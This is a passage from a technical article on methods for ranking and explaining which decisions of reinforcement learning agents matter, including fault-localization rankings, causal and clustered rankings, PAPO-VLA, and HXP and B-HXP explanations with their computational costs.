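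Each state then has four tallies. K₊ and K₋ count the successful and failed runs in which the agent kept its own action in that state, and D₊ and D₋ count those in which it took the default. Software testers have devised many formulas for turning such tallies into a score, and Pouget and colleagues use four of them. The standard versions score code by its association with failure, so we swap successes and failures to score decisions by their association with success. The table shows the scores for two invented states, each visited in 1,000 runs. In both states, the agent's own action leads to 600 successes and 200 failures. The default leads to 50 successes and 150 failures in state A, and to 150 successes and 50 failures in state B.

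| Measure | Formula | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | K₊ / √((K₊ + D₊)(K₊ + K₋)) | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Tarantula | x / (x + y), with x = K₊/(K₊ + D₊) and y = K₋/(K₋ + D₋) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Zoltar | K₊ / (K₊ + D₊ + K₋ + 10,000 · D₊ · K₋ / K₊) | 0.0036 | 0.0012 |
| Wong-II | K₊ − K₋ | 400 | 400 |
| Difference in success rates | K₊/(K₊ + K₋) − D₊/(D₊ + D₋) | 0.50 | 0 |

Taking the default action cuts the success rate from 75% to 25% in state A and makes no difference in state B. Three of the measures rank A above B, but Wong-II scores them equally because it leaves out the runs in which the agent took the default. None of the four measures gives the size of the effect, which appears only in the last row.

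These formulas measure correlation, but the program decides at random whether to override the agent in each state, so the difference in success rates estimates the causal effect of overriding it there. However, the agent in these runs doesn't behave quite like the original, because the program also overrides it in other states. If a run passes through 30 different states and the override rate is 20%, the program overrides the agent in about six of them.

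The choice of default action determines which actions count as important. If the default is to repeat the previous action, continuing in a straight line can't score highly, because the agent is already doing the default. When this default was used in a grid world where the agent had to walk through a gap in a wall, the highest scores were mostly at the turns. With a random action as the default, a step straight ahead along a narrow path could score as highly as a turn.

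### Keeping only the top-ranked decisions

Calculating the true importance of every decision takes too much computation in most environments, so Pouget and colleagues test their ranking indirectly. They build a "pruned policy", which follows the original policy in the top-ranked states and takes the default action everywhere else. They then restore the original policy in more and more states, from the top of the ranking down, and measure how much of the original reward the agent recovers. If the ranking is good, the agent should recover most of the reward with few states restored.

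The table shows how much of the original policy was needed to recover 90% of its reward when the default was to repeat the previous action. "Fault" refers to the fault-localization ranking and "random" to a random ordering of the states.

| Environment | States restored, fault | States restored, random | Steps following the policy, fault | Steps following the policy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
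| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

MiniGrid is a family of small grid worlds, CartPole is a pole-balancing task, and the other three are Atari games. The ranking does much better than a random ordering, but the share of states kept can be very different from the share of steps spent in them. In Demon Attack, keeping the original policy in 20% of the states is enough, but the agent spends 98% of its steps in those states. The pruned policy is therefore almost the same as the original, so the result is little help in identifying which decisions matter. The CartPole result is more convincing, since the agent can take the default action in 78% of its steps and still balance the pole nearly as well.

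The reporting also somewhat favors fault localization. At each level of pruning, Pouget and colleagues report the best of the four measures but give the random ordering only one try per trial. They also report the highest reward recovered with that share of states restored or fewer, because restoring a state sometimes makes the agent worse by sending it into an area where it still takes default actions.

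In 6 of the 23 Atari games, the pruned policy never recovered 90% of the reward, mainly because the agent took the default action in any state that had not come up during the ranking. In Boxing, such states made up 75% of those the agent visited, and it recovered only 30% of the original performance. Grouping similar states reduces this problem, but someone has to choose the grouping.

Another CartPole experiment compared a well-trained policy with a poor one. The two chose the same action about 80% of the time in the top tenth of states, compared with about 64% overall. Pouget and colleagues suggest that agents learn to get the most important decisions right first. If so, the decisions that matter most for success may not be the ones that distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one.

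### Why the causal ranking did no better

McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replace the fault-localization formulas with a direct estimate of an action's effect:

C(s, a) = V(s₀ | the agent takes a in s) − average of V(s₀ | the agent takes a random action a′ in s)

Here V(s₀) is the expected return from the start of the run, and the agent follows its usual policy at every other step. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and there is no discounting, this is the contribution score with a random action as the comparison action.

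McNamee and Chockler compared the two rankings in 20 MiniGrid environments where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. Pruned policies built from the causal ranking recovered about as much reward as those built from fault localization. They acknowledge no overall improvement but argue that the causal ranking is more direct and easier to interpret.

McNamee and Chockler used a similar procedure for both rankings and changed only the scoring formula. When a program overrides decisions at random, an action's correlation with success already reflects its effect, so a causal formula has little to correct. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that correlation is generally as good as causation for ranking actions. A better test would use ordinary records, such as the six-room robot's early runs, in which confounding can change the order of the actions.

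The pruned-policy test also uses only the order of the scores. If one formula gives two decisions scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.50, the pruned policies are identical. The test therefore can't detect an advantage of the causal score, which is that its size is meaningful. Finding a decision that is critical in a rare situation also barely improves a ranking's result, because such a decision has little influence on the average return.

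Both rankings score one state at a time, so they can miss the same things. Suppose an agent needs a key, and there is one on each of two tables. Its policy is to take the first key, and to take the second only if it doesn't already have one. If we override the agent only at the first table, it takes the other key and still succeeds, so the causal effect of the first decision is 0. In Pouget and colleagues' runs, overriding that decision does harm only when the program also overrides the agent at the second table, which happens about one time in five. Both rankings may place the two decisions near the bottom even though the agent fails if it takes neither key, and comparing the rankings wouldn't reveal this.

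*Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, by Levin and Chockler (2023), looks for such groups. It collects runs that succeeded although the program overrode most of the agent's decisions, and runs that failed although the program overrode few. As candidates for importance, it lists the decisions the agent kept in each successful run and the ones the program overrode in each failed run. It uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find states that tend to appear together in these lists. It then tests each group by letting the agent follow its policy only in those states.

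In the Atari games Bowling and Krull, these groups recovered most of the reward with fewer states than fault localization needed. Levin and Chockler infer that some decisions in Krull have little effect individually but matter a lot together. However, they chose these two games because the games suited the method best. They found no method that was best everywhere and recommend trying several.

### Computing importance from a model

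Sampling is unnecessary if the transition function is known. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) use this function to calculate the importance of every state, so that they can test whether a policy is safe. For each action, they compute the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve afterwards. A state's importance is the difference between these probabilities for its best and worst actions.

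This calculation finds important states that random runs would rarely reach. But it gives a state the same score whether the agent picks the best action there or the worst. It also assumes that the agent acts ideally afterwards. Applied to the courier's delivery, it would still give the ford a high probability even if the courier always turned back at the first muddy track, because a better policy would keep going.

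Pranger and colleagues reduce this gap in stages. They check what the agent does in the most important states, remove the other actions in those states from the model, and recalculate. With each round, the best and worst possible outcomes move closer to what the policy achieves. If even the worst outcome from a state is safe enough, they have proved that the policy is safe from there without checking every decision.

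### States that the agent has to pass through

Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021) also force random actions in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, but they do so to find the steps that have no substitute. Their agent first learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state after each action. To score a state on the agent's best path, a program runs many simulations from that state, each of which takes several random actions and then lets the agent follow its policy. The state's importance is the share of simulations in which the agent passes through that state again on its way to the goal.

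Sakai and colleagues interpret this as an approximation of an average causal effect:

ACE = P(goal | best action allowed in s) − P(goal | best action forbidden in s)

They take the first probability to be 1 because the agent reaches the goal when it follows its best path. The second probability is low if the agent must keep returning to s, where it can't take the action it needs.

They tested this in a grid world where the agent picks up a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Along the 20-step path, importance was highest around picking up the key at step 7, going through the door at steps 14 to 16, and reaching the goal at step 20. New agents learned the task faster when they received small rewards for the key and the door than when they received them at two other steps on the path. Rewarding more steps made no significant difference. People also preferred explanations built from steps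 with high importance to explanations built from random ones.

The measure resembles the action landmarks of classical planning, but it counts every return to a state as if no other route existed. Suppose a courier always uses the bridge. After a few random steps it is still nearby, so it walks back to the bridge, which gets an importance close to 1. Yet the courier could have used the ford, with a reach probability of 0.6, so the score reflects its preference for the bridge more than its need for it.

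The opposite error occurs when the agent can't go back. Sakai and colleagues give the example of a highway interchange. The car drives past it during the random actions and never returns, so the interchange gets a low score even though the choice made there matters. They suggest instead comparing the expected reward with and without the action, which is close to what McNamee and Chockler compute.

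### Sufficiency and necessity in robot training

PAPO-VLA (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a method for training vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most actions in a robot's continuous movements are tiny adjustments, and scoring all of them would take a lot of computation, so PAPO-VLA first selects a few "planning actions", such as when a gripper stops approaching an object and closes around it.

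To find these actions, the method measures how much each movement differs from the one before it, multiplies this change by a score for how well the whole run went, and selects the k actions with the highest results. The run's score is meant to exclude sudden movements caused by poor control. But every action in a run gets the same score, so it can't separate a deliberate grasp from a jerk in the same run.

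Each selected action then gets two scores, both based on replacing it with a slightly altered version:

- **Sufficiency (S)** is the expected reward with the original action minus the expected reward with the altered one, when the robot follows its policy afterwards.
- **Necessity (N)** makes the same comparison but keeps the rest of the recorded actions fixed.

Negative results count as 0. The overall importance is 2SN/(S + N), where S is sufficiency and N is necessity, so it is high only if both scores are high. Suppose the gripper closes slightly off-center. A robot that can see the problem corrects it, so sufficiency might be only 0.05. A robot that blindly repeats the recorded movements drops the object, so necessity might be 0.9. The overall importance is then about 0.09.

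Guo and colleagues define sufficiency and necessity as counterfactuals, such as whether a successful run would have failed with a different action. Their formulas, however, compare average reward across runs, so they estimate the effects of interventions rather than counterfactuals. Because the comparison action differs only slightly from the original, the scores measure how precisely the robot had to move, not whether it should have grasped a different object.

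The training algorithm normally gives every action in a run the same credit, based on how the run compares with others at the same task. PAPO-VLA adds a bonus to each action's credit in proportion to its importance. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, its model succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 91% for the best of the other models tested. The success rate fell to 87% without the sufficiency score and 89% without the necessity score.

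Success was 76% without either score, but comparing against that figure probably overstates the scores' combined benefit. The version without them has the same results in all four task categories as OpenVLA, an existing model in the same comparison, which suggests that it had no reinforcement learning at all. TGRPO, which uses a similar training algorithm without these scores, reached 81%. Higher success after training is only indirect evidence that the scores are accurate, since a bonus for abrupt movements in successful runs might help even if it doesn't match each action's true effect.

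## Scoring each action of a finished run against a chosen condition

The rankings in the previous section average over many runs, so they show which decisions an agent depends on in general. Saulières and colleagues designed History eXplanation based on Predicates (HXP) to explain a single run instead, such as one in which a drone drifted into a tree. The user supplies a finished run and a predicate, which is a condition that is true or false of a state. HXP then scores each action in the run by how much it raised or lowered the chance of meeting the condition.

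The condition can be success or another state, such as an agent being in a hole or four drones being in four different parts of a map. Users can score one run against several conditions, and an action that scores well on one may score badly on another.

### How HXP computes a score

To score an action a taken in state s, HXP works through everything that could have followed:

- It lists every possible next state, with its probability under the transition function.
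- In each of those states it applies the agent's policy, lists the possible next states again, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. It repeats this until the paths are k steps long.
- It adds up the probabilities of the paths whose final state meets the condition. Saulières and colleagues call this sum the utility, u(s, a).
- It does the same for every other action available in s and subtracts their average utility.

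The score is therefore

score(s, a) = u(s, a) − average of u(s, a′) over the other actions a′

The utility is the probability that the final state meets the chosen condition. Each action's score ranges from −1 to 1, and at either extreme, whether the condition is met depends entirely on whether the agent takes that action.

A score of 0 means the action was as good as the average alternative, but the choice may still have mattered. Suppose the agent takes an action with a utility of 0.5, and the three alternatives have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The score is 0, even though the alternative with a utility of 1 would have guaranteed the result.

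HXP works with any learning algorithm and ignores the agent's rewards, but it assumes that whoever computes the scores knows the transition function and that the policy is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same action in the same state. A deterministic policy keeps the number of paths down, because they branch only where the environment is random.

By default, the horizon k is the length of the whole run, regardless of where the action occurs. In a five-step run, the last action's score therefore depends on what could be true four steps after the run ended. The next section covers the effect of choosing a different horizon.

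### A high score for a fall that did not happen

Frozen Lake is a grid world in which an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal cell without falling into a hole. The agent moves in its chosen direction 60% of the time and slips to each side 20% of the time. Saulières and colleagues scored one five-step run against the condition that the agent ends up in a hole. The scores were −0.323, 0.315, −0.262, −0.294 and −0.119.

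Only the second action has a positive score. The agent tried to move left, straight towards a hole, so it had at least a 60% chance of falling in, but it slipped sideways and missed. Because the utility of moving left was at least 0.6 and the score was 0.315, the other three directions had an average utility of at least 0.285. The agent was in danger whichever way it tried to move, and trying to move left increased the risk.

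The high score is correct, because a contribution score compares what tends to follow from different actions and does not depend on what happened next in this run. Someone who wants to make the agent safer can use the score to find the riskiest move, but it explains poorly why the run ended as it did. Suppose an agent chooses a move with a 20% risk of falling into a hole when every alternative has a 60% risk, and it falls anyway. That move scores −0.4 for falling, even though the agent fell while making it. Saulières and colleagues suggest extending HXP to highlight the most important transitions as well as actions, which would show the user where luck decided the outcome.

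The scores are easier to match to events in the drone examples. Four drones fly over a windy map with trees, and each tries to keep the 3 × 3 square around it free of trees and other drones. One condition was that each drone is in a different quarter of the map. The blue drone started in the same quarter as the green drone and left on its first move. That move scored 0.819, and none of its later actions scored above 0.025 because they made little difference to the condition.

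In another run, the condition was that the yellow drone earns the maximum reward. Its first action scored −0.339 because it brought the drone closer to the red one. The next action scored 0.475. It was risky, but it was the only action that would start to move the two drones apart.

### Why exact scores are hard to compute

If every action has b possible outcomes, HXP must follow bᵏ paths of k steps for each action it evaluates. In Frozen Lake, each action has three possible outcomes, which gives 243 paths for five steps and about 3.5 billion for 20. Saulières and colleagues prove that a general shortcut would also solve a counting problem that computer scientists believe is hard, so such a shortcut is unlikely to exist.

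The problem is to count the cliques in a network. A clique is a group of points that all have direct links to each other, and a k-clique has k points. Saulières and colleagues turn this into a question about an agent:

- The agent stands on one of the network's n points, and its only action is to color that point red.
- After each action, it jumps to a random point that is not yet red.
- The condition, checked after k steps, is that the k red points form a clique.

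Every set of k points that includes the starting point is equally likely to end up red. The probability of meeting the condition is therefore the number of k-cliques containing the starting point, divided by the total number of k-point sets that contain it. Anyone who can compute the probability can therefore compute the number of these cliques.

Suppose a network has five points, A, B, C, D and E. A, B and C are all linked to each other, as are C, D and E, and there are no other links, so the network has two 3-cliques. An agent that starts at C colors two of the other four points, which it can do in six ways. Two of these complete a clique, so the probability of completing one is 2/6. From any other point it is 1/6. Multiplying the five probabilities by 6 and adding the results gives 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. This counts each clique three times, once for each of its points, so the number of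 cliques is 6/3 = 2. To make the probability a score, we can give the agent one alternative action, which ends the run without a clique and so has utility 0. The score for coloring then equals the probability.

Formally, computing the probability is #W[1]-hard when k is the parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · Nᶜ, where N is the size of the input and c is a constant (Bressan, Dell and colleagues, 2025, *The Parametrised Complexity of Counting Small Sub-Hypergraphs*). The running time may then grow very quickly with k, but for any fixed k it grows no faster than Nᶜ. *Counting Induced Subgraphs* (2019) describes #W[1] as a counterpart of NP for counting problems of this kind. It adds that no algorithm can count k-cliques in time f(k) · n^o(k) if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long it takes to solve a basic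 logic problem, is true. In that case, the exponent of n has to grow roughly in proportion to k.

The result applies to problems with a huge number of states. In the clique construction, a state includes which points are red, so 100 points give more than 10³⁰ states. A 10 × 10 Frozen Lake has only 100 states, so we can use the two rules for reach probability from the first section, which compute one number for each cell and each number of steps remaining. Five steps take about 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 multiplications, and 50 steps take 15,000. Following every path for 50 steps would instead mean tracing about 7 × 10²³ paths, most of which pass through the same few cells repeatedly.

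Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk make the same distinction in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. A "flat" description of a problem lists every state, while a compact one describes each state by the values of several variables, as a Connect Four position can be described by the contents of its 42 cells. They prove that for compact descriptions, computing a plan's chance of success is PP-complete even if the plan is a fixed list of actions. PP is a class of problems closely related to exact counting, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the hardest problems in it.

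### Keeping only the most likely outcomes

Saulières and colleagues save time by following fewer paths. They consider every outcome of the first k − n steps, then assume the most likely outcome for each of the last n steps. This reduces the number of paths from bᵏ to bᵏ⁻ⁿ. With k = 5 and n = 4, a Frozen Lake action has 3 paths instead of 243, and only the outcome of the action being scored is still random. Fixing that outcome too would leave a single path and a utility of either 0 or 1, which is not very informative. In their talk *Predicate-based explanation of Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023) describe another version that keeps the m most likely outcomes at every step.

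Saulières and colleagues tested the approximation on Frozen Lake, the drones and Connect Four. The wind pushes a drone left with probability 0.1, down with 0.2, right with 0.4 and up with 0.3. In Connect Four, the uncertainty comes from the opponent's replies rather than from chance. Nobody knows how an average opponent plays, so the researchers treated the move a second trained agent would make as the most likely reply. For each condition, they scored 1,000 five-step runs that ended with the condition true.

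| Problem | Similarity to exact scores, n = 1 | Similarity, n = 4 | Seconds per run, exact | Seconds per run, n = 4 | Same top action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.992 | 0.954 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 87% |
| Drones, condition on one drone | 0.991 | 0.961 | 28.19 | 0.81 | 87% |
| Drones, condition on all four | 0.992 | 0.967 | 27.69 | 0.80 | 89% |
| Connect Four | 0.995 | 0.918 | 21.51 | 0.33 | 76% |

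The last column shows how often the exact and approximate scores rank the same action first. This rate is well above the 20% expected from guessing, but Saulières and colleagues averaged it over n = 1 to 4, and agreement is probably lower at n = 4, where the approximation saves the most time. In Connect Four, n = 1 saves almost no time because the program has to query a neural network for each most likely reply.

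The similarity figures overstate how closely the two lists of scores agree. Saulières and colleagues divide the distance between the lists by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1. The largest distance would require every score to be 1 in one list and −1 in the other, but real scores are usually much closer to 0. A similarity of s corresponds to a typical error of 2(1 − s) per score, so 0.918 in Connect Four means an error of about 0.16.

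In a Connect Four game that the agent lost, the exact scores for losing were −0.053, −0.082, −0.046, 0.234 and 0.256. With n = 4 they became −0.167, −0.067, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.393, so the fourth action scored higher than the fifth. The similarity between the two lists is 0.921. A list of five zeros, which would be useless to the user, has a similarity of 0.919 to the exact scores.

The "exact" drone scores are exact only for a simplified problem in which the wind always pushes the other three drones to the right. Saulières and colleagues made this assumption because considering every combination of wind directions would have taken too long. With four wind directions for each of four drones, a single step has 256 possible outcomes, and five steps have about a trillion.

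### Estimating the same scores by random sampling

Rollouts avoid this explosion, because they sample paths at random instead of following all of them. The first section measured their accuracy with the standard error, which is unreliable for probabilities near 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality provides a guarantee for any probability and any number of rollouts. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the share of m independent rollouts that meet the condition, then

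P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

Suppose we want an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. We set ε = 0.05 and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.05:

- 2e^(−0.005m) ≤ 0.05, which means that e^(0.005m) ≥ 40.
- Taking logarithms gives m ≥ ln(40)/0.005 = 3.689/0.005, or about 738.

So 738 rollouts are enough for each action regardless of the horizon, the number of states or the number of possible outcomes, though a longer horizon makes each rollout longer.

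Estimating the score takes slightly more rollouts per action than estimating a single probability, because the score subtracts an average that also has an error. With A available actions and the same number of rollouts for each, the number required by Hoeffding's inequality is A/(A − 1) times as large. Frozen Lake has four actions, so keeping the error of a score below 0.05 takes 984 rollouts per action.

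The table shows how many transitions a program has to simulate to get one action's utility, either by following every path or by running 738 rollouts.

| Problem | Every path, 5 steps | Rollouts, 5 steps | Every path, 10 steps | Rollouts, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 363 | 3,690 | 88,572 | 7,380 |
| Drones, wind random for one | 1,364 | 3,690 | 1.4 million | 7,380 |
| Connect Four | 19,607 | 3,690 | 330 million | 7,380 |
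| Drones, wind random for all four | 1.1 trillion | 3,690 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7,380 |

For five-step runs in the two easiest problems, following every path takes less computation than sampling and gives an exact answer. Sampling takes less computation for five-step runs of Connect Four and for ten-step runs of every problem in the table. Sampling would also have let Saulières and colleagues keep the wind random for all four drones.

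Sampling also relaxes HXP's assumptions. It works with a simulator that produces next states, even if nobody knows their probabilities, and the policy can be random. Littman and colleagues point out that in compactly described problems, drawing a next state is easy even though computing a plan's exact chance of success is hard.

Researchers in formal verification call this approach statistical model checking. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) review its methods and recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval over Hoeffding's inequality, which requires more rollouts than necessary. For an error of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 rollouts and Clopper-Pearson at most 9,701. They also found that, of the ten tools that choose the number of rollouts for a required precision, only two defaulted to a method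 with a proven guarantee.

Saulières recommends statistical model checking to researchers who explain reinforcement learning agents. However, the HXP experiments compare the approximation only with exact scores, so they don't show whether it does better than sampling. Such gaps are common, as only 55 of the 238 works on explaining these agents in his survey compare their explanations with another method's.

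### Errors that more computing removes, and errors that it doesn't

Suppose an agent walks along an icy corridor with holes on one side. At each step it has a 20% chance of slipping into a hole, so its chance of falling within five steps is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With n = 4, HXP's approximation gives 20% because it includes the chance of slipping only on the first step. For each later step, it uses only the most likely outcome, which is that the agent doesn't slip.

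Repeating this calculation gives 20% every time. The error is a bias that only a lower n can reduce. Setting n = 1 raises the answer to 59%, but the program then has to follow 27 times as many paths. Sampling has no such bias. With 738 rollouts, the estimate would be within 5 percentage points of 67% at least 95% of the time, and more rollouts would narrow that margin.

Saulières and colleagues justify their approximation by assuming that leaving out unlikely scenarios doesn't greatly affect the scores. But the combined probability of these scenarios can be high, even if each one is unlikely. In Frozen Lake, the chance that four steps in a row have their most likely outcome is 0.6⁴, or 13%. For a drone exposed to the wind at every step, it is 0.4⁴, or less than 3%. The approximation works as well as it does partly because many of the omitted scenarios don't affect the condition, and partly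 because similar errors in the utilities of different actions cancel out in the score.

With 738 rollouts per action, the standard error of a score is at most about 0.02. This is close to the average error of HXP's approximation at n = 1, which is between 0.01 and 0.02. At n = 4, the approximation's average error is between 0.07 and 0.16.

With an error of up to 0.05, the blue drone's first move, which scored 0.819, still stands out as the important one, but actions with similar scores can't be ranked reliably. In their talk, Saulières and colleagues scored a winning game of Connect Four, and the last four actions got 0.304, 0.367, 0.092 and 0.080. If each score could be off by 0.05, even the order of the two highest would be uncertain. Separating 0.092 from 0.080 requires errors below 0.006, which takes about 60,000 rollouts for each of the seven possible moves.

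The chance of getting at least one score wrong also increases with the number of scores. A five-step run in Frozen Lake involves 20 probabilities, and if each has a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.05, we should expect about one to be off by that much. Keeping all 20 within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 1,337 rollouts per action. This is less than twice as many as before, because the number of rollouts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of estimates.

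Rare outcomes are the hardest to estimate. If one move has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash and another has a 1% chance, the second is ten times as dangerous, but an absolute error of 0.05 is too large to distinguish them. Budde and colleagues suggest specifying the error here as a percentage of the probability itself. Estimating a probability of 0.1% to within 10% of its value takes roughly 380,000 rollouts.

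This is also why sampling doesn't contradict the hardness result. In a network of 100 points with a single 10-clique, an agent that starts on one of the clique's points has about a one in 1.7 trillion chance of coloring exactly that clique. After 738 rollouts we would almost certainly estimate this probability as 0, which is well within 0.05 of the truth but useless for counting cliques. Saulières and colleagues prove that even deciding whether such a probability is above 0 is W[1]-hard.

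## How far ahead to look: explaining long runs backward

By default, HXP looks as many steps ahead as the run is long, which takes a lot of computation for long runs. A shorter horizon takes less, but it can change a score's size, rank and even sign.

### How the horizon can reverse a score

Suppose the courier needs eight steps to deliver the parcel over the bridge and three by the ford. Its chances of success are still 0.9 and 0.6, and waiting still fails. If we look only five steps ahead, no trip over the bridge finishes in time, so the bridge's reach probability is 0. The scores against the average of the other actions are:

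| Horizon | Bridge | Ford | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 steps | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 10 steps | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.75 |

With a horizon of 5, the bridge looks as bad as waiting, and with a horizon of 10 it is the best choice. Both sets of scores are correct. If the customer leaves after five steps, the courier should take the ford. But if someone picked a horizon of 5 only to save computing time, the scores will mislead anyone who wants to know whether the parcel arrives at all.

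*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes a similar effect in training language models. The same problems look substantially harder for the same model when the limit on response length is lower. A response cut off by the limit doesn't show that the model was unable to solve the problem.

The effect of a longer horizon also depends on whether the agent has to reach the goal by step k or, as in HXP, be there at step k. The chance of having reached the goal never falls as the horizon gets longer, but the chance of being there at a particular step can. Using HXP to find out whether the agent ever succeeded therefore requires a condition that stays true once met, such as "the parcel is at the house" rather than "the courier is at the house".

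Discounting works like a soft horizon, because multiplying a reward by γ for every step of delay gives the same expected value as ending the run with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, the run lasts ten steps on average. The bridge then has a value of 0.39 and the ford 0.44, so the bridge scores 0.39 − 0.22 = 0.17 against the average of the others, compared with 0.6 at a fixed horizon of 10. The average length is the same, but under the soft horizon many runs end before the courier can cross the bridge. The ford ranks above the bridge when γ is below about 0.92, and the bridge's score is negative when γ is below about 0.80.

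### Moving the goal instead of the horizon

Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024), in *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates*, propose a way to explain long runs with a short horizon. Their method, Backward-HXP or B-HXP, starts at the end of the run and replaces the user's condition with a nearer one as it works backward. The user chooses a window length l and a threshold δ, and the program then does the following:

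1. It takes the last l actions of the run and computes their exact HXP scores, looking l steps ahead.
2. It keeps the action with the highest score and notes the state in which the agent took it.
3. It finds a set of features of that state that made the condition likely to come true. These features become the new condition, or intermediate predicate.
4. It moves to the l actions before the one it kept and repeats the process with the new condition.

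The program stops when it reaches the start of the run, or when the state it has just noted has no chance of leading to the current condition.

In the paper's example, Bob works, shops, watches TV, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads. The user wants to know why Bob isn't hungry at the end. With l = 4, the program first scores napping, eating, watering the plants and reading, and selects eating. Just before he ate, Bob was hungry and the fridge was full, and these two features become the new condition. The program then scores working, shopping, watching TV and napping, and selects shopping. The explanation is that Bob went shopping, which filled the fridge, and then ate.

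To find the features in step 3, the program starts with the full description of the state and tries dropping one feature at a time. Without that feature, more states match the description. The program calculates what share of these states are at least as likely as the original state to lead to the condition l steps later. If the share is at least δ, it drops the feature permanently.

By Saulières and colleagues' definition, a Connect Four predicate with δ = 0.8 means that at least 80% of the matching positions are as promising as the one in the game. They interpret it as giving the agent at least an 80% chance of winning, but δ is not a probability of success. If the agent had a 50% chance of winning from the position in the game, the predicate would guarantee an average chance of only 40% across the matching positions. δ also counts every matching state equally, however rarely the agent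 visits it.

### What the shorter horizon costs

Computing an exact score over a whole 12-step run requires following 3¹² (about 530,000) paths per action in Frozen Lake and 7¹² (about 14 billion) in Connect Four. B-HXP follows 81 paths per action in Frozen Lake with a window of four steps, and 343 in Connect Four with a window of three.

But the program has to find the intermediate predicates, which requires counting states. Saulières and colleagues prove that this is also a hard counting problem. The advantage is that the difficulty comes from the number of features in a state instead of the length of the run. If the number of features, the window length and the number of outcomes per action stay fixed, the computation time grows in proportion to the length of the run.

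A state can also have a huge number of equally good predicates. In one example, the agent can still reach its goal if any half of a list of features have the value 1. With 20 features, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten, and each is a valid predicate from which no feature can be dropped. B-HXP finds only one, and which one depends on the order in which it tries to drop the features.

Rollouts can already score long runs with a reasonable amount of computation, so the main reason to use B-HXP is its intermediate predicates, which break a long run into smaller goals. It is still unclear whether these predicates help people understand an agent, because the experiments are worked examples without a user study.

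### Three runs explained backward

Saulières and colleagues show one run of 12 actions for each of the three problems they had used to test HXP. The user's condition was reaching the goal in Frozen Lake and winning in Connect Four. In the drone problem, the condition was that the blue drone's surroundings contained no trees and didn't overlap with another drone's. The first row for each problem gives scores for the user's condition, and later rows give scores for intermediate predicates.

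| Problem | Actions scored | Scores | Action kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 9 to 12 | −0.001, 0.04, 0.012, 0.114 | 12 |
| | 8 to 11 | 0.006, −0.008, 0.102, 0.087 | 10 |
| | 6 to 9 | −0.0003, 0, −0.001, −0.0003 | 7 |
| Connect Four | 10 to 12 | 0.726, 0.099, 0.16 | 10 |
| | 7 to 9 | −0.006, 0.03, 0.113 | 9 |
| | 6 to 8 | 0.003, 0, 0 | 6 |
| | 3 to 5 | 0.003, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Drones | 10 to 12 | 0.114, 0.063, 0.056 | 10 |
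| | 7 to 9 | 0.008, 0.006, 0.002 | 7 |
| | 4 to 6 | 0.053, −0.013, 0.09 | 6 |
| | 3 to 5 | 0.034, −0.036, 0.023 | 3 |

In Frozen Lake, the highest score falls from 0.114 to 0.102 and then to 0. The first intermediate predicate was that the agent is 13 moves from its starting point, which on this map describes the two cells next to the goal. The second was much narrower, requiring the agent to be in one particular cell, to have come from one particular neighboring cell, and the hole it was tracking to be in a particular place. On slippery ice, the agent is very unlikely to meet all three requirements four steps later whatever it does, so every action scores about 0.

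The program then stopped because it calculated that the state before the seventh action had no chance of leading to the second predicate. But in the run, the agent satisfied the predicate three steps after that state, so the chance of doing so within four steps can't be 0. The program got 0 because it checked only where the agent would be after exactly four steps. If it had counted every path that satisfied the predicate within four steps, it could have continued.

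In the first Connect Four window, the tenth move scored 0.726 and the winning move only 0.16, which suggests that the game was largely decided two moves before it ended. Three of the four moves that B-HXP kept helped set up the winning diagonal, but the sixth and third moves scored only 0.003. As B-HXP worked backward to them, the predicate became so specific that, given the height of each column, only one arrangement of the tokens could satisfy it. The explanation leaves out the eleventh and twelfth moves, which scored 0.099 and 0.16 for winning itself, because B-HXP keeps only one action per window.

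In the drone run, the highest score drops from 0.114 to 0.008, then rises to 0.09 because the next predicate was easier for the drone to influence. The actions B-HXP kept fit the drone's strategy of moving away from trees and other drones. As in the Connect Four run, the first two actions have no scores.

The predicates are also uncertain, because the program tested each feature on at most ten sampled states. With δ = 0.7, as in Frozen Lake, it drops a feature if at least seven of the ten states pass. If the true share of passing states is only 0.5, it still drops the feature 17% of the time. The drone run used δ = 1, which is meant to ensure that every matching state is at least as good as the original. But if the true share is 0.9, all ten samples pass 35% of the time.

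A larger sample would have been feasible. With 738 samples per test, the number that gave an error below 0.05 for rollouts, the slowest of the three explanations would have taken at most about 16 minutes instead of 13 seconds.

### A cause of a cause of a cause

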